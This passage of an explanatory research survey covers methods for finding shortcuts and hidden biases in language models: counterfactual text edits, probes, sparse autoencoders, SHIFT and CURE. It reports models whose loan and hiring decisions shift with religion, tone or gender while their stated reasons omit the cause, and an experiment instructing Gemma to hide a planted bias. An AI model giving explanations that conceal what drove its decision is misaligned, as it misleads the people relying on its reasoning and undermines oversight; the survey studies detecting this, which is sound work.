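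In the paper's main example, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision on a loan. Claude rejected one version, saying the applicant had too much debt, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Neither response cited religion as a factor. Over 2,500 inputs, Claude approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than those with a majority religion. When its decision changed, it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses.

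They report 52 such effects across the models and tasks, though many are variants of the same concept. The average effect was 3.4 points. Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. Researchers had already identified the gender and race effects in hiring by hand, but three other concepts were new.

| Concept | Task | Model and effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
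| Formal instead of casual tone | Loans | Gemma 3 12B, 3.3 points; Gemma 3 27B, 4.4 |
| Flawless English instead of frequent errors | Loans | Gemma 3 12B, 3.5 points; Gemma 3 27B, 4.8; Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.1 |
| Spanish skills | Hiring | QwQ-32B, 4.0 points |

The effect of tone resembles the bias of the program that approved only formal funding proposals. It is much weaker, but it occurs in finished models and nobody planted it. The effect of errors makes typo benchmarks harder to interpret, because a model may get the meaning of a misspelled application right and still rate the writer lower.

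About a third of the 52 effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, even though they passed a strict test. The likely reason is that the intervals treat the two sets of decisions as independent, while McNemar's test accounts for the pairing. The intervals are therefore probably too wide, and they don't discredit the results.

Arcuschin and colleagues also checked whether the method could find biases they had created. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or reject applications because of a certain concept, and either to hide this or to state it openly. The method detected 34 of 40 hidden biases and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. The experiment tested only concepts the program had already proposed, so it provides little evidence about which ones the program misses.

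A single run can also miss real effects. In five runs on the loan task, the method found that Gemma 3 12B was sensitive to gender every time, to tone and to the quality of English four times, and to minority ethnicity only twice.

The condition about stated reasons is too narrow for studying spurious correlations in general, because a feature can be a bad reason for a decision even when the model's response mentions it. Arcuschin and colleagues found that English proficiency on job applications raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, far more than any of the 52 reported effects. They excluded this result because 79% of the model's responses cited the applicant's English.

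### Edits that change more than the concept

The examples in *Biases in the Blind Spot* show how hard it is to change only one concept. In one pair, an applicant wants $73,937 for a holiday. The casual version says the money is for a nice vacation, to "just relax and have some great times". The formal version calls the vacation "much-needed" and adds that it will allow "my family and me to recharge". Gemma 3 27B rejected the casual version and approved the formal one. The formal version also mentions a family and a need for rest, which the quoted part of the casual version does not, so tone may not be what changed the decision.

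The Spanish example has a similar problem. The edit gives the applicant fluent Spanish and experience of translating documents, which most employers would count in their favour. In a separate check on Gemma 3 12B, Spanish skills raised the acceptance rate by 0.7 to 2.6 points, depending on how the language model worded the edits. Willingness to relocate, which the method had not flagged as a bias, raised it by 2.2 to 3.1 points. Some of the effect of Spanish may therefore be the ordinary benefit of adding something useful to a CV.

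Arcuschin and colleagues tried to separate Spanish from its cultural associations by comparing it with French, German and Mandarin, using 200 pairs for each model and language. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points. French and German had little effect, while Mandarin had a clear effect on only one model. The researchers suggest that the models may respond to the ethnicity that Spanish implies. However, none of these results remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the comparison didn't include QwQ-32B, the only model with the original bias.

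The gender results are more convincing because the researchers tested them in both directions. Some concepts counted the male version as *x*⁺ and others the female one, and the models favoured women in both cases. If the models preferred whichever version the editor had strengthened, they would have favoured men when the male version was *x*⁺. Many of these edits also changed only names and pronouns, so accidental differences between the versions are less likely. Similar reversals for tone or language skills would strengthen the newer findings.

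### Cues that nobody proposes

All of these methods can test only the candidates that their generator proposes. When UNMASK replaced GPT-4o with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the new model's early candidates included nine of the original ten patterns. This suggests that the method doesn't depend on one particular generator, but both models may overlook the same patterns.

UNMASK's rediscovery of known shortcuts is also weaker evidence than it seems. Researchers have written about negation and word overlap in MNLI since 2018, so GPT-4o's training data probably described them. The model's instructions also gave word overlap and length ratios as examples of what a rule could measure, and these account for four of the ten final patterns. A harder test would be to plant an unusual correlation in new data, such as Zhou and colleagues' link between Hemingway's style and the label, and see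 whether the generator proposes it.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* also steers the search by instructing o3 to consider what a biased or dishonest person might use, and to pay special attention to protected attributes such as gender and race. This is sensible for a fairness audit, but it favours human prejudices over cues that only a language model would pick up. For example, few people would suspect that a sequence of parts of speech could lead a model to name a country.

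A search that finds nothing is therefore hard to interpret. Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the first half of their method to RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical filter. They note that the data may contain no spurious cues, or that their rules may be unable to describe them. People can add concepts to the list in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, which helps with cues that an expert would suspect. If neither people nor language models would suggest a cue, it would have to come from another source, such as the model's internal activations.

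## Can a model's internal representations show what text edits miss?

If a model treats formal and casual proposals differently, its activations (the lists of numbers it computes while processing text) must also differ, even if no single word marks a proposal as formal or casual. Researchers can therefore look for shortcuts in the activations without first guessing what to edit in the text.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders

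A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations instead of the text. Suppose a model represents each funding proposal with just two numbers:

| Proposal | First number | Second number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal, deserves approval | 3 | 2 |
| Formal, does not deserve approval | 3 | 0 |
| Casual, deserves approval | 1 | 2 |
| Casual, does not deserve approval | 1 | 0 |

A probe that subtracts 2 from the first number gets a positive result for every formal proposal and a negative result for every casual one. Formality is therefore present in the activations, but the model may not use it. A model that approves a proposal whenever the second number is above 1 ignores formality, while one that approves whenever the first number is above 2 relies only on formality. The probe gives the same result in both cases, so to tell them apart we have to change the first number and see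 whether the decision changes. This is a perturbation test on the activations.

Even if the model uses formality, that may not be wrong. Whether it is depends on the task, as with text edits, and no measurement of the activations can answer that question.

A probe needs labelled examples, so somebody has to suspect formality beforehand. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a network trained to split activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. For an activation *x*, it computes

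*x* = Σᵢ *fᵢ*(*x*) *vᵢ* + *b* + *ε*(*x*),

where *vᵢ* is the direction of feature *i*, *fᵢ*(*x*) is how active the feature is, *b* is a constant and *ε*(*x*) is whatever the features fail to capture. For a nurse's biography, the sum might come to 4 times one feature plus 3 times another, plus a small remainder. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly. If the first responds to texts about women and the second to texts about hospitals, they label the features accordingly. The labels are interpretations and can be mistaken.

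### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The best-known use of sparse autoencoders against shortcuts is SHIFT, a method introduced by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained classifiers to distinguish professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender and profession coincided perfectly, so nothing in the labels favoured one over the other. SHIFT then has four steps:

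1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's predictions, and keep the influential ones.
2. Have a person inspect these features and decide which are irrelevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model reads a text.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies, with those features still removed.

The first step provides evidence that the model uses a feature, and in the second a person judges that it should not. That judgement replaces the counterexamples missing from the data. The person must be able to recognise when a feature responds to gender, but doesn't need to know in advance that gender is the problem.

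Marks and colleagues applied SHIFT to two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They judged irrelevant 55 of the 67 influential features in Pythia and 43 of the 46 in Gemma. The table gives accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among those four groups.

| Classifier | Pythia: all | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: all | Gemma: worst group |
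| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

The original Pythia classifier's predictions matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, compared with 54.0% after the removal, which is close to the 50% expected if gender had no influence. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the improvement depended on choosing the right ones. Retraining helped Gemma most, probably because the removal had also damaged information about profession. Retraining did not bring the bias back, even though gender still predicted every label.

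### Did SHIFT find a concept or a list of words?

Words such as "she", "his" and "Mrs" make gender easy to identify in a biography. A method that detected only such words could do well on this task, so doing well doesn't show that SHIFT can find a shortcut that isn't marked by specific words.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) provide evidence for this objection in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They compared removing features from different parts of Pythia, including the embedding, where the model has looked up each token but not yet combined it with its neighbours, so a feature can respond only to single tokens.

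| Where features were removed | Accuracy on profession |
| --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 59% |
| Embedding and later layers | 88% |
| Embedding only | 86% |
| Later layers only | 84% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from features for single tokens. Critics of the original experiment found that ten embedding features did slightly better than the 45 others combined, and much better on the worst group (72.3% versus 58.5%).

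The critics also deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biased biographies and trained an ordinary classifier on the remaining text. Without a sparse autoencoder, this classifier reached 93.7% on the balanced test and 89.2% for the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. The result depends on which layer the classifier uses, and accuracy was only 86.5% with the layer that Marks and colleagues used.

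This objection is to the test, and SHIFT might still work on cues spread across a whole text, such as formality or the imitation of Hemingway, both of which misled the models in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*. Those cues would make a much better test because they can't be removed with a list of words.

### From SHIFT to a benchmark

Karvonen and colleagues also turned SHIFT into an automatic score for comparing sparse autoencoders. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the removal achieves:

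*S* = (*A*_removed − *A*_biased) / (*A*_balanced − *A*_biased),

where the three accuracies are those of the classifier after the removal, the biased classifier, and one trained without the bias. The results of Marks and colleagues before retraining would give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86 for Pythia and about 0.30 for Gemma.

In one version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces the human judge. Its agreement with human labels was only moderate, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The other version uses no judge and instead trains a probe to predict gender, then removes the features that contribute most to that probe.

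The second version is faster, but it requires someone to name and label the spurious attribute, so it loses SHIFT's appeal as a way to find unknown shortcuts. A high score shows that a sparse autoencoder isolates gender well when gender labels are supplied, but not that a person browsing the features would have noticed the problem.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes this version, under the name Spurious Correlation Removal, among eight measures applied to more than 200 sparse autoencoders. A companion score, Targeted Probe Perturbation, checks whether removing the features for one class, such as one profession, harms the probe for that class and leaves the others intact. With most designs, sparse autoencoders with more features did worse at removing spurious correlations. The researchers suspect that these autoencoders split a broad concept into many narrow features,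 which makes the concept harder to remove completely.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found both scores unreliable. Chanin created artificial activations from 16,384 known features, which allowed him to build a sparse autoencoder that was perfect by construction. On Spurious Correlation Removal, it scored below 11 of 35 ordinary trained ones. When 50 or more features were removed, better sparse autoencoders tended to score lower on this measure. On a real model, both scores fell during training when 500 features were removed, as if training made a sparse autoencoder worse.

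Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, advises against using either score. The scores are still used, for instance in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which appeared six months later. The audit concerns how well the scores rank sparse autoencoders, so it provides little evidence on whether SHIFT with a careful human judge would work on a harder task.

### Reasoning features that respond to phrases

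SHIFT also depends on labelling each feature correctly. If a feature labelled "reasoning" actually responds to the word "therefore", a person would wrongly keep it. Researchers often assign such labels by comparing two sets of texts and picking the features more active in one. But texts with worked reasoning also differ from other texts in vocabulary and style, so this procedure can itself rely on a spurious correlation.

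Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often this happens. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They inserted a few of the words most strongly associated with each feature into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this significantly raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features.

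That range includes small effects, and the researchers tried several ways of inserting the words and counted the strongest result. In the detailed results for their main models, 23% to 66% of features showed a large effect.

They examined 248 of the remaining features. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature responded to, then wrote two kinds of text to test the guess. One contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and the other paraphrased reasoning that had strongly activated the feature, changing the style but keeping the content. Every feature failed this test of whether it tracked reasoning. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "The problem asks", regardless of what followed, and stopped activating when a paraphrase avoided them. Surface edits are therefore useful for checking a feature's label, even where they can't reveal a model's shortcut.

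The test was strict because Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly could easily fail. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may spread reasoning across many features, in which case no single feature would pass. The results show that these labels were unreliable, but not that the models lacked representations of reasoning.

They give a mathematical reason to expect the problem. Training penalises sparse autoencoders for every active feature, which favours a cue concentrated in one direction over a behaviour spread across many. In their simplified model, the penalty subtracts a fixed amount from each component and sets anything smaller to zero. If that amount is 0.2, a cue with strength 1 in a single direction is reduced to 0.8. Reasoning with the same total strength (measured by Euclidean norm), spread over 100 directions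 at 0.1 each, disappears. Formality might also disappear if a model represents it in many small ways.

Such features can also be unstable under small edits. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that even subtle typos lead models to activate more spurious concepts.

### Which of two coinciding features does a classifier learn?

It is hard to predict which of two coinciding features a classifier will learn. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Gemma-2-2B that followed gender more than profession. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues trained one on the same model for the same two professions, and it followed profession more, with 86% accuracy on profession and 64% on gender. They found that training settings, such as batch size, affect the balance.

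A larger series of experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, was designed to find a general rule. In one experiment, the training texts were Spanish passages containing code and English passages of prose, so the classifier could separate them by language or by the presence of code. The test texts were Spanish prose and English code, for which the two criteria give opposite answers. After fine-tuning, the model sorted them by language.

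The researchers repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features, including formality, capital letters, sycophancy and lying. They found that they could give each feature a single number, its strength, such that

log-odds in favour of feature A over feature B ≈ *s*_A − *s*_B.

Chess ratings similarly use one number per player to predict the outcome of a match. If language had a hypothetical strength of 9 and code a strength of 4, the classifier would favour language by 5, or odds of about 150 to 1. When the researchers left a pair out and predicted its winner from the other pairs, they were correct 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for probes.

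Fine-tuned models and probes often learned different features from the same texts. The rank correlation between their feature strengths was only 0.63. A probe mostly relied on whichever feature changed the model's average activations more. Fine-tuning also picked up rare marks that hardly affect the average, such as a random string planted once in a passage. A probe on the original model therefore poorly predicts which shortcut fine-tuning will produce.

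The difference between fine-tuned models and probes grew when the prompt named the feature to look for. Fine-tuned models usually relied more on that feature, while probes that averaged over the passage barely changed. Exaggerating the weaker feature, for example by making every sentence a lie, also affected fine-tuned models much more than probes.

Lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest features for both methods. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn to detect a style instead, if all the lies in its training data shared that style. Counterexamples helped, and their number mattered more than their share of the data. In a separate test, the researchers added texts with one of the two missing combinations, labelled by the weaker feature. The classifier then handled the remaining combination correctly in 69% of cases, but it usually failed when the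 other feature was much stronger.

Strength doesn't fully explain which feature a model learns. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned mood. When the confident texts were sad and the hedged ones happy, it learned confidence instead. AI systems did most of the work in this series, and its designers think at least one of their conclusions is probably wrong, though they put the chance that the overall picture is right at about 80%.

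### Removing the concept from the representation

Another approach skips the search for individual features and tries to remove concepts from the representation as a whole. Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CURE*, start from a text's embedding, here meaning the list of numbers that a model produces for the whole text, and proceed as follows:

1. GPT-4o labels the concept each training text is about, and a classifier learns to predict that concept from the embedding.
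2. A small network, the content extractor, learns to alter the embedding so that the concept classifier can only guess.
3. A second network tries to rebuild the original embedding from the altered one. The better it succeeds, the less other information the extractor has thrown away.
4. A final network brings the representation of the original text close to that of the altered version, and the sentiment classifier trains on the result.

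The extractor's training objective combines the two goals:

*L* = *L*_concept + *λ* *L*_content,

where *L*_concept is low when the concept classifier's predictions are spread evenly, *L*_content is the error in rebuilding the embedding, and *λ* sets the balance. Without the second goal, the extractor could simply make all texts look alike. When Kocak and colleagues left out the rebuilding network, RoBERTa's accuracy on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp fell from 91.5% to 79.8%.

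They trained sentiment classifiers on reviews whose concepts were strongly correlated with the label, then tested them on reviews where each concept was equally common in positive and negative texts.

| Accuracy on balanced concepts | Films, ordinary training | Films, CURE | Yelp, ordinary training | Yelp, CURE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT | 81.7% | 84.0% | 89.8% | 92.0% |
| MPNet | 79.3% | 81.5% | 89.0% | 90.8% |
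| RoBERTa | 78.8% | 83.5% | 89.3% | 91.5% |

CURE does better in all six comparisons, usually by about 2 points. The headline gain of 10 points is in a different measure, F1, which combines precision and recall. RoBERTa's F1 on film reviews rose from 74.9 to 84.5, but the other two models gained only about 1 and 2 points on the same reviews.

The evidence that CURE removed shortcuts is indirect. The test reviews were about different concepts from the training reviews, so some of the gain may come from handling unfamiliar topics better. Even if one concept classifier does no better than chance, a new classifier trained on the altered embeddings might still recover the concept information. CURE can also remove only the concepts that GPT-4o labels, although Kocak and colleagues describe it as needing no prior knowledge of the shortcuts. If GPT-4o labels reviews by topic, CURE could miss a shortcut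 based on formality.

CURE also does not identify which concepts the original classifier was wrong to use. Kocak and colleagues argue that some correlations are worth keeping, and they include a setting that strengthens a concept's influence. One of their examples is humour, because most of the film reviews that GPT-4o labelled as humorous were positive. Another is a model trained on one hospital's records and used only there, where the same correlations should continue to hold. Neither example is completely reliable, because a hospital can change its procedures and a humorous review can be negative.
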